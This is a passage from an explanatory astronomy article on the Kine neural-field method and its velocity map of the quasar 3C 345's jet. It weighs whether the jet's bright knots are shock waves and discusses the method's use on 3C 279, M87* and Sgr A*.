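2. The first signal travels 10 light-years in the same time, so it is only about 0.07 light-years ahead when the second signal leaves.
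3. The second signal therefore arrives about 0.07 years, or 27 days, after the first.

We see the knot move 0.87 light-years sideways in 27 days, which is 11.9 times the speed of light.

The same reasoning works for any speed and angle. Let β be the knot's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, θ its angle to the line of sight, and T the number of years between the two signals. The knot moves βT sin θ light-years sideways, and the signals arrive T(1 − β cos θ) years apart. Dividing the distance by the time gives the apparent speed, in units of the speed of light:

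β_app = β sin θ / (1 − β cos θ).

Astronomers usually describe such high speeds with the Lorentz factor, Γ = 1/√(1 − β²), which is 12 for the knot in this example. The table shows what happens to a knot with this Lorentz factor at different angles:

| Angle to line of sight | Sideways distance in a year (light-years) | Gap between arrivals of signals sent a year apart | Apparent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
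| 1° | 0.017 | 1.3 days | 4.8 |
| 3° | 0.052 | 1.8 days | 10.8 |
| 5° | 0.087 | 2.7 days | 11.9 |
| 6.8° | 0.118 | 3.8 days | 11.2 |
| 15° | 0.258 | 13.7 days | 6.9 |
| 90° | 0.997 | 365 days | 1.0 |

At 1 degree, the knot stays closest behind its own light but hardly moves sideways. At 15 degrees, it moves sideways much more, but its light gets well ahead of it. The apparent speed peaks when cos θ = β, which is at 4.8 degrees for this knot, and reaches βΓ, or just under 12c. The range of angles for 3C 345, 3 to 6.8 degrees, includes this peak, so the uncertainty in the angle changes the expected apparent speed by only about 1c.

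An apparent speed also implies a minimum Lorentz factor, √(1 + β_app²), whatever the angle. The fastest knots in the video appear to move at 13 times the speed of light, so their Lorentz factor must be at least 13, which is unremarkable for a quasar. In *Polarimetric Observations of 15 Active Galactic Nuclei at High Frequencies*, Jorstad, Marscher and colleagues estimated Lorentz factors from about 5 to 40 for blazar jets, with most quasar knots at 16 to 18.

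To find the true speed, astronomers can turn the formula around, as Röder and colleagues do:

β = β_app / (β_app cos θ + sin θ).

At an angle of 5 degrees, an apparent speed of 10 times the speed of light corresponds to a true speed of 99.51 per cent of the speed of light, and an apparent speed of 13 times corresponds to 99.71 per cent. Large differences in apparent speed in the video therefore come from tiny differences in true speed or small changes in direction.

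### From angles to speeds

The VLBA measures a knot's motion across the sky as an angle per year. Converting this to a speed requires the distance to 3C 345, which depends on the assumed cosmology. Röder and colleagues assume a flat universe where matter makes up 30 per cent of the energy density and dark energy the rest, with a Hubble constant of 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec. Under these assumptions, one milliarcsecond at the distance of 3C 345 corresponds to 21.7 light-years.

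The expansion of the universe also lengthens the time between two signals by a factor of 1.593, just as it stretches the radio waves. Astronomers correct for this by multiplying the speed by the same factor, so a motion of 1 milliarcsecond a year corresponds to 21.7 × 1.593, or about 34.5 times the speed of light.

With this conversion, 11 times the speed of light is about 0.32 milliarcseconds a year. A knot at this speed takes a year and a half to cross the width of the VLBA's nominal beam, but only about four months to move 0.113 milliarcseconds, the video's effective resolution. The sharper video can therefore show motion over much shorter periods, if there are enough observations.

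### Measuring velocity throughout the jet

Earlier studies of 3C 345 measured the speeds of individual knots. *Doppler boosting effect and flux evolution of superluminal components in QSO 3C345* (2022) refers to only 27 knots from 38 years of observations. Foschi told Live Science that Kine makes it possible to measure "the projected velocity at any point in the jet". Projected velocity includes only motion across the sky.

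The team obtains these velocities with optical flow, a computation of how brightness moves from one frame to the next. Stepanyuk and Kozarev (2026), in *Velocity-field estimation techniques for on-disk solar coronal bright fronts*, use it to follow waves across the Sun, and write the optical flow equation for the two directions on an image as

Iₓu + I_y v + Iₜ = 0.

Here Iₓ and I_y are the slopes of the brightness in the two directions on the image, Iₜ is how fast the brightness changes at a fixed point, and u and v are the two components of the velocity. For example, suppose a knot moves west, and the brightness at one point on its leading edge falls by 20 units per milliarcsecond towards the west. If that point brightens by 6 units a year, the knot is moving at 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3 milliarcseconds a year.

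One equation can't determine two unknowns. It gives only the motion up or down the slope in brightness, so a smooth, even stretch of jet could slide along its own length without any visible change. Optical-flow algorithms therefore need another assumption. The Lucas–Kanade method assumes that all the pixels in a small window move together and finds the velocity that fits them best. Horn–Schunck computes the whole velocity map at once and penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring points. Farnebäck's method fits a quadratic function to the brightness around each pixel in both frames and calculates how far the function has shifted.

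Neither Space Daily nor IAA-CSIC says which of the three algorithms the team used. All three combine information from neighbouring pixels, so the velocities at adjacent pixels aren't independent measurements, even though IAA-CSIC describes the analysis as "pixel by pixel". In smooth parts of the jet, the estimated velocity may come largely from brighter or more uneven areas nearby.

### What optical flow needs

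The optical flow equation is accurate only if features move a short distance between frames. Mertens and Lobanov (2015) explain in *Longitudinal and transverse velocity fields in parsec-scale jets* that this was an obstacle for radio astronomers, because tracking methods from computer vision usually need many closely spaced images. A similar problem arises in images of the Sun. In the eruption that Stepanyuk and Kozarev studied, the wave moved 14 to 28 pixels between frames, although its bright rim was only 11 pixels wide. Farnebäck's method handles such jumps by first comparing coarser versions of the images.

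Kine's video avoids large jumps between frames because the team can evaluate the network for any date. With one frame a month, a knot that appears to move at 11 times the speed of light would shift 0.027 milliarcseconds between frames, about a quarter of the effective resolution. Because the frames are evenly spaced, each velocity also covers the same length of time. But the extra frames contain no new measurements, and optical flow doesn't distinguish false motion in a video from real motion. SaraerToosi and colleagues used optical flow to reveal false motion in a plain neural field's video of simulated gas.

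Optical flow also works best when changes in brightness come mostly from motion. Suppose the knot in the earlier example is fading, which lowers the brightness at the point on its leading edge by 1 unit a year. The point then brightens by 5 units a year instead of 6, and the equation gives a speed of 0.25 milliarcseconds a year. On the trailing edge, the brightness drops as the knot moves away, and fading makes it drop faster, so the equation gives 0.35 for the same slope and rate of fading. Each error is equivalent to 1.7 times the speed of light, which is more than the difference in speed between the knots and the plasma around them, about 1 times the speed of light. The errors cancel when averaged over a whole symmetrical knot, but they would matter in a detailed map of the velocities within it.

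Schinzel and colleagues found that, at 15 gigahertz, real knots in 3C 345 reach their peak brightness about 3.2 years after leaving the core, on average. One side of a knot's path looks too fast while the knot brightens, and the other side does while it fades, so averaging over the knot's whole life should remove part of the error.

Gaps in the observations add another uncertainty. Frames of the video are up to 5.7 months from the nearest observation. In that time, a feature that appears to move at 11 times the speed of light shifts by 0.15 milliarcseconds, slightly more than the effective resolution, so the network has to place it visibly away from where the VLBA last recorded it.

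Suppose the network places a knot 0.05 milliarcseconds too far along the jet in the middle of an 11.4-month gap between observations. The knot's apparent speed would be too high by 3.6 times the speed of light during the first half of the gap and too low by the same amount during the second. Its average speed over the gap would still be right, because the observations at either end determine where it started and finished.

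### Earlier velocity maps of jets

Researchers had mapped velocities in jets before Kine. Mertens and Lobanov's method, WISE, divides each image into patterns of different sizes and finds the same patterns in the next image. It matches the largest patterns first, then uses their motion to narrow the search for the smaller ones inside them. This lets it measure shifts as small as a quarter of the beam. *Wavelet-based decomposition and analysis of structural patterns in astronomical images* (2014) tested WISE on real MOJAVE images and on a simulated jet with two groups of features moving at different speeds.

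In 69 images of the quasar 3C 273, WISE found nearly all the knots that the MOJAVE team had fitted by hand, and measured very similar speeds. Mertens and Lobanov found two main apparent speeds in the nearby jet of M87, around 0.5 and 2.25 times the speed of light, using eleven VLBA observations made about three weeks apart. They also found faster motion along the jet's southern edge than its northern one, which could mean that the jet rotates.

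WISE measures the velocities of separate patterns, while optical flow on Kine's video produces a continuous velocity map. IAA-CSIC describes the result for 3C 345 as the first complete measurement of how the plasma's velocity varies in different directions. Both methods track changes in brightness, so neither can directly measure the speed of plasma that glows evenly.

### How the new speeds compare with earlier ones

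Speeds published for 3C 345 since the 1990s are hard to compare because astronomers have used different cosmologies. Ros, Zensus and Lobanov, in *VLBA Monitoring of the QSO 3C 345*, give the speeds of two knots as 5.1/h and 5.7/h times the speed of light, where h is the Hubble constant divided by 100. *Total intensity and polarized emission of the parsec-scale jet in 3C345* uses the same conversion, in which 1 milliarcsecond a year corresponds to 19.7/h times the speed of light. If h is 0.7, that is about 28 times the speed of light, compared with 34.5 in the newer cosmology. A knot can therefore seem faster in one paper than in another only because the conversion is different.

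The angular motions don't have this problem. The table converts all of them, including four from Homan and colleagues (2009) in *MOJAVE VII. Blazar Jet Acceleration*, at 34.5 times the speed of light per milliarcsecond a year:

| Study | Observations | Motion (milliarcseconds a year) | Apparent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ros and colleagues | 1995–1996, 22 GHz | 0.26 and 0.29 | 9–10 |
| Schinzel and colleagues | 1979–2009, several frequencies | About 0.36 for most knots, 0.46 for two | 12–16 |
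| Homan and colleagues | 15 GHz, published in 2009 | 0.24–0.37 | 8–13 |
| Röder and colleagues | 2015–2023, 43 GHz | 0.29–0.59 | 10–20 |
| Kine, knots | 1995–2022, 15 GHz | 0.29–0.38 | 10–13 |

The measurements from the 1990s are the least certain. Ros and colleagues observed at only three epochs within a year, which left an uncertainty of 0.08 milliarcseconds a year, or nearly 3 times the speed of light. The values from Schinzel and colleagues apply to knots more than 0.7 milliarcseconds from the core.

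Knots seem to move much more slowly closer to the core. Schinzel and colleagues measured one knot, C9, moving at 0.099 milliarcseconds a year within 0.3 milliarcseconds of the core, and at 0.378 milliarcseconds a year further out. Its apparent speed rose from about 3.4 to 13 times the speed of light. The plasma may really accelerate, but a bend in its path could have nearly the same effect. A knot with a constant Lorentz factor of 12 would appear to speed up from 3.4 to 11.9 times the speed of light if its path turned from 0.7 to 5 degrees away from the line of sight.

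Kine's results are most directly comparable to those of Homan and colleagues, who also used observations at 15 gigahertz. They measured four knots with apparent speeds of 8.3, 11.1, 12.0 and 12.9 times the speed of light, and the slowest was the furthest from the core. Three of the four speeds fall within Kine's range. This agreement suggests that Kine measures the motion of bright knots correctly, but it isn't independent confirmation because both studies use MOJAVE data.

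The results at 43 gigahertz differ more. Röder and colleagues list two knots that appear to move at about 20 times the speed of light, well above any speed reported from Kine's video. These knots may be unusually fast. Röder and colleagues also think observations at 15 gigahertz mostly show the jet's outer layer, while those at 43 gigahertz show plasma further inside, so the two sets of observations may show plasma moving at different speeds.

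Fitting knots can also introduce errors larger than the published uncertainties. For one knot, Röder and colleagues obtained an apparent speed of 10.8 ± 0.2, but an earlier study at the same frequency found 14.9 ± 0.4.

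## Are the bright knots in the jet shock waves?

Most astronomers think the bright knots in jets are shock waves. A shock wave should move clearly faster than the plasma it passes through. In the video of 3C 345, however, the knots move at 10 to 13 times the speed of light and the plasma around them at 9 to 12 times, so the two ranges overlap. The polarization doesn't match the usual picture of a shock either. Foschi and colleagues therefore propose a different cause for these knots.

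### What the shock model predicts

A shock forms when a disturbance moves through plasma faster than pressure waves can. The plasma ahead can't move aside in time, so the disturbance squeezes it into a denser layer. *VLBA polarimetric monitoring of 3C 111* (Beuchert, Kadler and colleagues, 2017) traces the use of this idea for jets to papers by Königl in 1981 and by Marscher and Gear in 1985. A shock could start, for example, when the region near the black hole ejects a burst of fast plasma that runs into slower plasma further out.

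Compression makes the plasma glow more brightly because it packs the electrons together, gives them more energy and strengthens the magnetic field. The shock front always advances into the plasma ahead, so a knot should move faster than its surroundings. Its fractional polarization should also be higher, because compression makes a tangled magnetic field more orderly.

A simple calculation shows how much more orderly. Suppose the field is equally strong, on average, in every direction, and a shock travelling along the jet compresses the plasma by a factor N in that direction. The field lines that run across the jet move closer together, so that part of the field becomes N times stronger. The part that runs along the jet stays the same. For plasma seen from the side, the fractional polarization is then roughly

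m = 0.7 × (N² − 1)/(N² + 1),

where 0.7 is about the highest value that a perfectly uniform field can produce. Without compression, N is 1 and the polarization is zero. A compression of 1.5 gives 27 per cent.

We see the plasma of 3C 345 roughly from the side, even though its jet points almost straight at us. Fast plasma concentrates its radiation forwards, so the waves that reach us at about 5 degrees to the jet set off at nearly right angles to it, as measured by an observer moving with the plasma.

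### What the team found

The flow's speed of 9 to 12 times the speed of light is an average for the region containing the knots, according to Space Daily, so the team didn't compare the knots with a slower part of the jet elsewhere. Foschi told Live Science that the similar speeds of the knots and the flow were unexpected, since a shock should move faster than the fluid around it.

Ned Oliveira reports that the team also found no link between the knots and the peaks in fractional polarization that strong shocks should cause. Pablos Rivera (2026) reports in *Kine* that the most strongly polarized areas lie away from the knots.

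Foschi told Live Science that the result calls the shock model into question for 3C 345 but doesn't invalidate it in general. Some of the publicity goes further. The headline of Parolari's article, for example, says that astronomers have misinterpreted the black hole's flashes for decades.

### How much faster should a shock be?

The midpoints of the two speed ranges differ by only about the speed of light. Whether that is enough for a shock depends on how fast pressure waves travel in the plasma. The published reports don't give the minimum difference required, but standard shock formulas allow a rough estimate.

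In plasma so hot that its particles move at nearly the speed of light, pressure waves travel at 1/√3, or 58 per cent, of the speed of light. A shock front has to move faster than this relative to the plasma ahead. The table shows how such a shock would look if the plasma ahead were moving at an angle of 5 degrees to our line of sight, with an apparent speed of 10.5 times the speed of light. The values are for a tangled magnetic field that is too weak to affect the motion.

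| Compression, N | Apparent speed of the front | Apparent speed of the compressed plasma | Fractional polarization, seen side-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 18.0 | 12.0 | 15% |
| 1.5 | 18.5 | 13.2 | 27% |
| 2 | 19.2 | 15.1 | 42% |

In a year, even the weakest of these fronts would move about 0.2 milliarcseconds farther than the plasma ahead of it, nearly twice the video's effective resolution. If the knots moved with the fronts, the team would almost certainly have noticed the difference.

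The compressed plasma behind a weak front is harder to rule out. At 12 times the speed of light, it would be faster than its surroundings by only 1.5 times the speed of light, and a knot's fading alone can cause errors that large in parts of the velocity map. But the front would keep moving ahead of this plasma, so if the plasma stayed bright, the knot's length would grow by about half a milliarcsecond in three years. If the plasma faded quickly, the bright region would stay close to the front and move at the front's speed. Measuring how the knots change in length could therefore help test for weak shocks.

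By the same formulas, if a knot with an apparent speed of 11.5 is the front of a shock in hot plasma, the plasma ahead of it can have an apparent speed of at most about 5. The team measured roughly twice that.

In cool plasma, a shock could be much slower. At a viewing angle of 5 degrees, apparent speeds of 11.5 and 10.5 times the speed of light mean that the knot moves through its surroundings at about 9 per cent of the speed of light. That would be enough for a shock if pressure waves were slower. However, a strong magnetic field also speeds up pressure waves, and Röder and colleagues found signs of one in this jet. They measured how the core's position changed with frequency in May 2018 and concluded that the magnetic field held more energy than the particles. Their estimate covers only one month and the region around the core, so conditions may differ further out.

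A collision between fast and slow plasma complicates the comparison because it creates two shocks. One moves forward into the slow plasma ahead, and the other moves back into the fast plasma behind. The compressed layer between them moves at an intermediate speed. For example, a knot with an apparent speed of 11 could lie between plasma at 8 ahead and plasma at 14 behind. The average speed of its surroundings would also be 11, so the knot would seem to drift with the flow. The team's velocity map could help because it should show the plasma's speed ahead of and behind each knot separately.

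### Is the measured flow really the plasma?

All these comparisons assume that optical flow measures the speed of the plasma between the knots, but it tracks changes in brightness, which needn't move with the plasma. A wave on a lake travels towards the shore while the water mostly moves up and down. If the faint structure between the knots of 3C 345 consists of weaker shocks, we would be comparing strong shocks with weak ones, and their speeds could easily be similar.

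The calculation can also make the speeds of the knots and the rest of the jet look more alike, because a nearby knot can dominate the result in a smooth stretch. An average over the region may include the knots as well. If the knots moved at 17 times the speed of light and covered 40 per cent of the region, while the rest moved at 10 times, the average would be 12.8. The knots would then seem to differ from the rest by 4.2 instead of 7.

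The team could test for these effects with another simulated jet, in which knots move at 11.5 times the speed of light through faint, uneven plasma moving at 5 times the speed of light. Those are the speeds a shock in hot plasma would require. If Kine and optical flow recovered both speeds, the similar speeds in the real jet would be strong evidence against such shocks. If they gave nearly the same speed for the knots and the plasma, the similar speeds in the real jet would be little evidence either way. In its published tests, the team checked whether Kine recovers motion, but Ned Oliveira's account doesn't include a test with knots and plasma at such different speeds.

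### Why a shock might not show a polarization peak

The prediction of a polarization peak depends on the magnetic field before the shock arrives. A tangled field becomes more orderly, but a field that mostly runs along the jet can become less so. Let A be the average squared strength of the field across the jet and L that of the field along it. The formula then becomes

m = 0.7 × (N²A − L)/(N²A + L),

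where a negative value means that the waves vibrate at right angles to the jet, and a positive value means that they vibrate along it. The next table compares three cases:

| Field before the shock | No compression | N = 1.4 | N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly along the jet (L = 2A) | −23% | −1% | 23% |
| Tangled (L = A) | 0% | 23% | 42% |
| Mostly across the jet (A = 2L) | 23% | 42% | 54% |

In the first case, a moderate shock almost removes the polarization and a stronger one restores it at right angles to its original direction, but neither produces a peak.

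This matters because astronomers disagree about the direction of the magnetic field in 3C 345. Röder and colleagues think it runs along the jet at 15 gigahertz, in which case the missing peaks are only weak evidence against shocks. Foschi and colleagues think it runs in rings, and so mostly across the jet. A shock should then have raised the fractional polarization, so the missing peaks would be much stronger evidence against shocks.

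The team's main reason for favouring rings is that the polarization pattern persists throughout the video. A shock and a ring-shaped field both make the waves vibrate along the jet, so the direction of polarization at any one moment can't distinguish between them. But a shock compresses the field only where it is, so its polarization should travel outwards with the knot. A knot that moves 0.32 milliarcseconds a year covers 3 milliarcseconds in less than ten years, so several generations of knots passed through the inner jet while the pattern stayed the same. A field that belongs to the jet itself explains this more easily than a series of shocks.

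The larger helix that IAA-CSIC's statement mentions could look like a set of rings, because its field lines would lean one way on the near side of the jet and the other way on the far side. In a symmetrical jet, the radio waves from the two sides mix, and the slanted parts of their polarization cancel. The remaining polarization looks like that of a field running straight across the jet or straight along it, depending on how tightly the helix is wound. VLBA images could therefore show rings in one part of the jet and lengthwise lines in another, even if the field is helical in both.

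Cancellation can also hide a polarization peak. Ros and colleagues, reporting VLBA observations from 1995 and 1996, warn that overlapping components with different polarization directions can cancel each other and leave what look like separate patches of polarized emission. They also cite models from 1994 in which the polarized emission near a young shock is weak where the total emission is strong. Gómez, Foschi's thesis supervisor, led the development of those models. The lack of a peak is therefore weaker evidence against a shock close to the core than further along the jet, where knots are older and easier to separate.

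### What else could make the knots bright?

According to Ned Oliveira, the team suggests that the knots are regions with more magnetic energy, and that their direction and speed make them look even brighter. Pablos Rivera describes the extra magnetic energy as a local rise in magnetic pressure.

A stronger field makes the same electrons radiate more. Magnetic pressure is proportional to the square of the field's strength, so a 50 per cent rise in pressure means a field about 22 per cent stronger. In a typical jet, this would increase the radio emission by around 40 per cent. The stronger field wouldn't necessarily raise the fractional polarization, which depends on how orderly the field is, not on its strength. If the region drifts with the plasma, it also moves at the same speed as its surroundings. The explanation therefore fits both of the team's main observations.

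The weakness of the magnetic explanation is that a region of high pressure tends to expand, yet these knots remain visible for years. Something would have to hold them together, such as the tension of the ring-shaped field lines or a lower gas pressure inside the knots. Neither report describes how the extra magnetic energy gets there.

Motion towards us can brighten a knot even if nothing changes in the plasma. The Doppler factor,

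δ = 1/(Γ(1 − β cos θ)),

measures this effect, and the brightness of a knot rises with roughly the cube of δ. If plasma with a Lorentz factor of 12 turns from 5 degrees to 4 degrees from our line of sight, δ increases from 11.5 to 14.1, which makes the plasma look 1.9 times brighter. Its apparent speed barely changes, from 11.9 to 11.8 times the speed of light. A small change of direction could therefore create a bright knot that keeps pace with its surroundings. The bend would have to travel outwards with the plasma, though, because a bend in a fixed place would produce a bright spot that didn't move.

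Twisted filaments could provide such bends. In 2023, Fuentes, of the Kine team, and colleagues reported threadlike filaments in the jet of another blazar, 3C 279. They proposed that, instead of shocks, bright spots appear where a filament turns towards us. Their study supports the idea that filaments can produce bright spots, but it concerns a different jet and shares some researchers with the Kine work. Röder and colleagues cite it in their discussion of 3C 345, where the knots follow curved paths that suggest a helix. The possible causes they list include instabilities in the flow, a slowly wobbling jet and a pair of black holes at the centre.

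*The first proper motion measurement of the acceleration regions* (2025) also considers a strong magnetic field as an alternative to a shock, this time for knots in the much smaller jets of SS 433, a star system in the Milky Way. If the jets slow down, plasma would enter one of the knots at no more than 2,100 kilometres a second, probably too slowly for a strong shock to accelerate particles there. A locally stronger magnetic field could then explain the bright emission. If the jets keep a constant speed, plasma could enter at 10,000 to 20,000 kilometres a second, and a strong shock would be possible. As in 3C 345, the conclusion depends on the speed of the plasma around the knot, which is harder to measure than the speed of the knot.

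### Earlier evidence for shocks

Live Science quotes only Foschi on the new result, so its report doesn't show what astronomers outside the team think of it. Earlier studies of 3C 345 mostly favour shocks.

Ros and colleagues found that a knot called C8 was unusually bright in polarized emission at 22 gigahertz in late 1995. The radio waves from C8 vibrated across the jet, while those from the core and another knot, C7, vibrated along it. They suggested that a shock in a curved jet explained this. Ros, Zensus and Lobanov concluded in their full analysis, *Total intensity and polarized emission of the parsec-scale jet in 3C 345* (1999), that shocks dominate the emission out to about 1.5 milliarcseconds from the core. They thought the interaction between the jet and its surroundings becomes more important further out.

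The direction of polarization is part of this evidence. At 15 and 22 gigahertz, it followed the inner jet, as expected from compression by a shock. At 5 gigahertz, the jet's emission was about 15 per cent polarized, with the waves vibrating across the jet. But a ring-shaped field would also produce polarization along the inner jet, so these observations fit Foschi's explanation about as well. They cover only three dates within a year, too short a period to show whether the pattern stayed in place as the knots moved on.

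Röder and colleagues observed on many more dates and also interpret the moving knots as shocks. At 43 gigahertz, they report a magnetic field across the jet and apparent speeds of about 14 to 18 times the speed of light. From late 2021 to late 2022, they saw a highly polarized feature as large as the core slowly separate from it. They took its polarization as a sign of moving shocks. Kine's video has little or no data on this feature because its observations end in 2022.

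The higher speeds at 43 gigahertz might suggest that the knots outrun the plasma. At a viewing angle of 3.4 degrees, a knot with an apparent speed of 16 times the speed of light would move through plasma with an apparent speed of 10.5 times the speed of light at a relative speed of about a third of the speed of light. That is too slow for a shock in hot plasma, although the fastest knots would come closer. Combining the two measurements is also risky, since the different frequencies may show different layers of the jet.

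Earlier work linked a burst of gamma rays from 3C 345 to a new knot passing through a stationary feature near the core. Astronomers often interpret such features as standing shocks, so the burst could have come from one shock running into another. Röder and colleagues found a less consistent relationship between knots and gamma-ray bursts. Three knots crossed a stationary feature around the time of a small burst in mid-2017, but a knot that emerged in mid-2016 had no matching burst. The much stronger gamma-ray activity between 2021 and 2023 didn't match the appearance of any single knot.

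The case for shocks is stronger in 3C 111, a much closer galaxy. Beuchert and colleagues, who include Gómez, studied 36 MOJAVE observations from 2007 to 2012 and found that patches of polarized emission moved outwards with the bright knots. This test differs somewhat from the one the Kine team applied to 3C 345, because polarized intensity tends to be high wherever a jet is bright, even if the fractional polarization is ordinary.

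But they also found that the direction of polarization turned by at least 180 degrees over some 65 light-years. In the same part of the jet, the flow suddenly narrowed and the brightness temperature jumped. They concluded that moving shocks were passing through a standing shock, but noted that nobody had yet worked out consistently what polarization this should produce.

*Observational Evidence of an Internal Shock Collision in the Relativistic Jet* (2026) reports an event in 3C 111 that resembles the textbook model more closely. A fast knot caught up with a slower one that had left the core earlier, and the two gradually blended. The paper presents this as direct evidence of an internal shock. The event at least shows that features in the same jet can move at clearly different speeds, which the model requires.

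Both interpretations could be correct, because we see the two jets from different angles. The study of the collision puts the jet of 3C 111 at about 16 degrees to our line of sight. With a Lorentz factor of 6, a turn of one degree towards us would make a knot there look only about a third brighter, whereas the same turn can nearly double the apparent brightness of a knot in 3C 345. Small bends are therefore a less convincing explanation for the knots of 3C 111 than for those of 3C 345.

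Gómez has continued to consider shocks in other jets. In a study he led, the Event Horizon Telescope (2026) published polarized images of the blazar OJ 287, observed in April 2017, that show three bright components. In a statement about the study, Heidelberg University describes a radial magnetic field pattern as characteristic of the shock compression seen in other jets.

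## Where else has the method been used, and what else could it image?

Astronomers had already used Kine on a second jet before the *Nature* paper appeared. In July 2026, Müller and colleagues presented the Event Horizon Telescope's images of 3C 279, a blazar whose inner jet seems to point even more directly at us than that of 3C 345. Kine was one of three programs that made images from the telescope's data, and it also produced sharper images from VLBA observations at a lower frequency.

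### The jet of 3C 279

The Event Horizon Telescope observed the blazar 3C 279 on 13, 17 and 18 April 2021, at frequencies around 230 gigahertz. Its main targets on those nights were M87* and Sgr A*, and astronomers used 3C 279 to calibrate the instruments. The team analysed two frequency bands from each night, which gave six sets of data. Three programs, Comrade, DoG-HiT and Kine, each made one image from each set, for a total of 18. Comrade computes a large sample of images that fit the data, and DoG-HiT relies only on closure quantities, which aren't affected by errors at individual antennas.

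The programs largely agreed. Their images show a bright centre with hook-shaped bends and weaker patches to the north and south, and the spacing and relative brightness of these features are similar across the images. According to the positions in the study, the northern patch lies about 136 microarcseconds from the brightest spot. That is more than five times the array's resolution, so the programs didn't need super-resolution to separate the two.

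This agreement makes it unlikely that the main features are artifacts of Kine's network. DoG-HiT's result also counts against faulty antenna calibration as the cause. But all three programs had to fill the same gaps in the Fourier plane, so they could all have made the same mistake there. The study doesn't specify whether Kine fitted the three dates together or separately, so the comparison tests only its images for those dates, not the frames between them.

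The team made two conflicting images with CLEAN. The one without the northern patch disagrees with the other programs' images. To make it, the astronomers added a large, smooth blob to the model, discarded more of the data from baselines that included the Greenland Telescope, and corrected the antennas' amplitudes more strongly. Müller and colleagues couldn't attribute the difference to any single step. They consider the northern patch plausible because it needs smaller corrections and appears at other frequencies, but they caution that not every imaging method recovers it reliably.

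The team chose Comrade's images as its main set because only Comrade estimated the uncertainty. A sample of 500 Comrade images showed that the faint emission between the northern patch and the centre was at the limit of detection, which Kine's images alone would not have shown. The team therefore left that emission out of its analysis of motion.

The team measured the motion by fitting Gaussian components instead of using optical flow on a Kine video. The fastest component had an apparent speed of 10.2 ± 4.3 times the speed of light. The study therefore doesn't test the kind of velocity map the Kine team made for 3C 345.

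### Older observations of the same jet

Kine's second application was closer to its use on 3C 345. The team used it on VLBA observations of 3C 279 at 43 gigahertz from BEAM-ME, Boston University's monitoring programme, and fitted many epochs together. The array's resolution at this frequency is about 116 microarcseconds, and the northern patch is only slightly farther than that from the brightest spot. Kine's images from four dates around April 2021 all show the core stretched northward.

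Four matching frames are weaker evidence than four independent images would be, because Kine uses the same network weights for every date. If the network puts a false extension in one frame, the frames a few weeks earlier and later will probably show it too. Fitting each date separately would be a simple check, though it would reduce image quality somewhat.

A comparison over several years is more convincing. The team compared three observations at 230 gigahertz, from 2011, 2017 and 2021, with the Kine images at 43 gigahertz closest to them in time. The images at both frequencies show the same change in the innermost jet's direction between those years. Smoothness over a few months can't easily explain a match across gaps of six and four years.

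The Event Horizon Telescope resolves finer detail than the VLBA, but its three observing campaigns on 3C 279 in ten years are too few to show whether the inner jet wobbles regularly, responds to its surroundings or changes direction for some other reason. The VLBA has observed 3C 279 much more often, so a Kine video made from its data could show how the jet changed between those campaigns.

### Sagittarius A*, the original target

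According to IAA-CSIC, the team designed Kine for observations in which the telescopes measure too little at any one moment to produce a reliable image. Sgr A* is the most prominent example, because the gas around it changes within minutes while an observation lasts hours.

Radio astronomers normally combine those hours of measurements as though they were all taken at once. Nilipour and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for Sgr A*. A visibility from the start of the night and one from four hours later belong to different pictures, and there may be no single picture that fits both.

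A sharp picture must use only a few minutes of data, because a bright spot in orbit would blur over a longer time. Suppose the spot circles 25 microarcseconds from the centre, roughly where SaraerToosi and colleagues expect the moving structures in their simulations, and completes an orbit in 30 minutes. In five minutes it goes a sixth of the way round, ending 25 microarcseconds from where it started, which is about the Event Horizon Telescope's resolution.

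During those five minutes, the Earth turns by 1.25 degrees, so each pair of telescopes stays at almost the same point of the Fourier plane, and eight telescopes provide at most 28 different points. In comparison, a knot in 3C 345 takes about a year and a half to cross the VLBA's beam. The array observes it six or seven times in that period, yielding about 1,750 averaged visibilities, although many come from nearly the same points.

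The Event Horizon Telescope's 2022 image of Sgr A* is an average. It shows the ring that persisted through the observations but not how the gas moved. To show the motion, astronomers need to reconstruct a video directly, using some assumption that connects one moment to the next. Kine relies on its network's bias toward gradual change for this.

It is unclear whether this preference is enough for Sgr A*, because a plain neural field produced false motion in simulations of the black hole. Only a test with known motion can show whether Kine does better.

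### What the M87* test can show

Ned Oliveira reports that the team has tried Kine on Event Horizon Telescope observations of M87*, but he gives no results. He says the researchers also consider the method suitable for rapidly varying sources, including Sgr A*.

M87* is an easier target. It has about 1,500 times the mass of Sgr A*, and the time gas takes to orbit grows in proportion to the mass. An orbit that takes 30 minutes around Sgr A* would take about a month around M87*. Astronomers can therefore combine a whole night's data into one image of M87*, as they do with a jet.

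The table compares the four targets. The third column gives roughly how long a moving feature takes to shift by the width of the array's beam.

| Target | Observations | Time to move one beam | Kine's use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3C 345 | VLBA, 15 GHz | 18 months | Video covering 27 years |
| 3C 279 | VLBA, 43 GHz | 2 to 4 months | Images from many epochs |
| M87* | Event Horizon Telescope | 5 days | Test, no figures reported |
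| Sgr A* | Event Horizon Telescope | 5 minutes | No video reported |

A good result on M87* would show that Kine can handle the Event Horizon Telescope's sparse coverage and unstable phases, but it would be little evidence that Kine can image motion within a single night. IAA-CSIC describes 3C 345 as the opposite extreme to Sgr A* and concludes that one method works at both. The 3C 345 work demonstrates only the slow extreme, and the team doesn't appear to have published a Kine video of Sgr A* yet.

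### Plans for a film of a black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope's next major goal is to film a black hole. Shep Doeleman, a Harvard astrophysicist who helped lead the work on the first image of a black hole, discusses this goal in a *Quanta Magazine* interview, *How Do You Take a Picture of a Black Hole?* (2026). According to the magazine's introduction, such films may be possible by the early 2030s.

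More telescopes would help. The planned 23-telescope array would have 253 pairs, so even a five-minute snapshot could contain almost as many visibilities as a whole MOJAVE session on 3C 345. The real number would be lower, since telescopes on opposite sides of the Earth can't all see Sgr A* at the same time.

In 2021 the array gained a 12-metre telescope at Kitt Peak in Arizona and NOEMA, a group of antennas in the French Alps. Both observed Sgr A* on 17 April 2021, the same night as one of the sessions on 3C 279. These Sgr A* data should be better suited to a video than those from 2017.

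The best sites for new telescopes may depend on the reconstruction method, so SaraerToosi and colleagues suggest taking it into account when planning the expansion. For example, a program that assumes orbital motion may still work with gaps in coverage that would cause errors in a neural field without that assumption.

### Hundreds of monitored jets

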